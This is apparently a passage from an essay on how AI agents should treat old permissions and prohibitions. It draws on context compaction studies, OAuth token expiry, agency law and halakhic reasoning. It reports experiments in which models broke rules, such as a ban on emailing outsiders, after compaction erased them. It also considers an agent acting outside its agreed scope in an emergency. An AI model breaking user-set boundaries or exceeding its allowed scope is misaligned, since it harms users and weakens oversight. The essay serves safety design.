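A presumption of continuing status starts from the last known status, and compaction can erase the record of what that was. Suppose that half of all users tell an agent to leave something alone, and that summaries drop 36.8 percent of these instructions but never invent one. Out of 1,000 sessions, 500 include such an instruction, and the summary drops it in 184 of them. The instruction is therefore missing from 684 summaries, including the 500 from sessions where the user never gave it. An agent that finds no such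 instruction in its summary should not treat this as permission, because there is still about a 27 percent chance (184 in 684) that the user gave one.

Keeping the instruction out of reach of compaction helps. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule they could still see, but after compaction they broke the rules in 30 percent of runs. In a follow-up with three models and company-specific rules, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message, a set of instructions that the software leaves intact. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also reduced violations to zero. Chen's summaries were unusually short, and violations were less common when the summaries could be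 longer.

Claude Code has a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that when a user states a boundary in conversation, Claude Code does not store it as a rule, so compaction can erase it. A user who needs a guarantee can add a rule that blocks the action.

### Permissions that expire

Computer systems have long had to deal with old permissions. When someone lets an app read their calendar, the calendar service usually gives the app an access token, a string of characters that the app presents with each request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets the service limit the token to certain actions and a set time, often an hour. When it expires, the app can use a second, longer-lasting token to request a new one, but the service refuses if the user has withdrawn permission in the meantime.

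Some services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, not whether the user has revoked it. In effect, they presume that the permission continues until the token expires, and then check. With a one-hour token, a user who withdraws permission after ten minutes may have to wait another fifty for the withdrawal to take effect. If users are equally likely to withdraw at any point in the hour, the average delay is thirty minutes. Halving the token's life halves the average delay but doubles the number of renewals.

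Expiry would have limited the risk in `scratch` only by chance, because it depends on the age of the permission, and the problem on Thursday was the new files. A token valid until Friday would have let the agent delete the project, and one that expired on Monday night would have stopped it from deleting ordinary rubbish on Tuesday.

Users can also confuse the two kinds of control. Telling ChatGPT to ask before it uses an app does not cancel the access the app's provider has granted. OpenAI says the user has to disconnect the account to stop future access.

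### Authority that outlasts its revocation

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal, the person being represented, has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority is what the principal's conduct reasonably leads outsiders to believe the agent is allowed to do.

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jewellery shop had regularly paid for goods that his manager ordered from a supplier. The manager left, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because nobody had told the supplier that the manager had left.

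This rule protects the supplier, not the manager, who knew that his authority had ended. It does not help an AI agent decide whether it may use an old permission. It is more relevant when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the user tells the main agent on Wednesday to stop deleting files, but nobody tells a second agent. The second agent had no reason to stop, just as the supplier had no reason to refuse the order. But apparent authority only determines who pays for the lost files. To prevent such losses, the *Model Spec* requires an agent to make sure that any other agents it uses respect later changes, including requests to stop. Rabban Gamliel had a similar aim when he banned cancelling a bill of divorce where the agent could not hear of it.

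The rules on actual authority fit Thursday's problem better. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that actual authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For example, an agent told to sell a field at the price of farmland should stop if someone finds oil under it. The owner has not changed the instructions, but they were based on facts that no longer hold. The appearance of a new project in a folder of rubbish is a similar change in circumstances.

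### Do the halakhic distinctions help?

Halakha has no authority over software, so its distinctions are useful here only if the reasons behind them also apply to an agent.

One is whether the earlier status was ever established, which was the Tosafot's doubt about the cheese from the defective cow. On Monday the user allowed the agent to delete the files then in the folder, but nobody gave permission for the twelve files that arrived later. The rabbis likewise held that appointing an agent to betroth a woman did not cover women who became free to marry later, but computer users often do want an instruction to cover future cases. Someone who says "keep this folder clear from now on" means to include files that do not exist yet. The agent can use the distinction to identify what to ask about, but it has to find the answer in the user's words.

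A second distinction is whether there is a visible change, like the shortage of water in the pool at Yavneh. The new files are also a visible change, and they suggest that someone now uses the folder for something else. The analogy is imperfect because the pool itself had changed, while the permission may be the same even though the folder has changed. The *Restatement* better explains why the new files matter, since its test is whether the user would still consent.

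The duty to ask when asking is easy applies most directly to AI agents. An agent whose user is online is in the same position as the Passover tenant whose landlord is in town. The agent can also check the dates of the files before asking anyone. This reasoning applies beyond Passover because a presumption substitutes for information, and is harder to justify when the information is very easy to get.

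Reversibility has less support in halakha as a general test. The cook may eat her lentils even though she cannot undo the meal. The rabbis did consider reversibility in some cases, such as when a circumcision might be fatal. For an agent that deletes files, reversibility probably matters more than any of the other three tests. If the agent presumes wrongly but has moved the project to a bin from which it can be restored, the user loses a few minutes instead of the whole project.

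### Should prohibitions last longer than permissions?

The presumption of continuing status applies equally to "forbidden" and "permitted". In Claude Code, however, a boundary lasts until the user lifts it, while an approval normally covers one action. A closer parallel in halakha is Rabbenu Tam's view that, under Torah law, one may presume that an agent did his job only when the presumption leads to a stricter result.

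There are good reasons for the difference. Obeying a prohibition that the user no longer cares about usually wastes a little time, whereas relying on a permission that the user would no longer give may destroy something. Outdated prohibitions are also easier to discover, because an agent that stops for one can tell the user, who can then lift it. An outdated permission may go unnoticed until the agent has used it.

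Compaction works in the opposite direction, because summaries lose "don't touch this" about six times as often as "build this". Losing a permission does little harm, since the agent only has to ask again. It is therefore more important for software to preserve prohibitions than permissions.

But the rule needs limits. "Don't email the client before Tuesday" ends on Tuesday, and an agent that still refuses on Wednesday has misread it. A prohibition can also become dangerous, as when a server that the user said not to touch starts to overheat. The agent should urgently try to reach someone. If nobody answers, it could arguably take a reversible step such as pausing a heavy job, but the *Model Spec* would not allow that outside the agreed scope.

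It can also be hard to tell which kind of instruction an agent has. "You may delete files in `scratch`" is a permission, but "delete files only in `scratch`" also forbids deleting files anywhere else. If the whole instruction expires on Monday night, the agent should treat the permission as ended but still follow the prohibition.

### The cost of asking

If an agent asks before every action to avoid relying on old permissions, people stop reading the questions. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a user who expects to approve nearly everything has little reason to look closely. OpenAI also warns that too many trivial confirmations could teach people to accept every request.

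Asking is less useful when the user is inattentive, because the question is less likely to prevent a mistake. If a question takes one minute and a mistake loses five hours, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 300, assuming the user always notices a bad request. If the user notices only one in three, the chance has to be above 1 in 100.

One response is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions that users would otherwise have to approve. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This saves users' attention for cases where the software has run into trouble, though the classifier can make mistakes.

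Agents can also ask fewer and better questions. On Thursday the agent can check the dates and, if Monday's permission has not expired and plainly covered the old files, delete those without asking. It can then ask one question about all twelve new files, mentioning that they appeared after Monday and that it has found no backup. If the user wants to keep them, the agent should save that answer as a rule, because an answer left only in the conversation may be lost at the next compaction.
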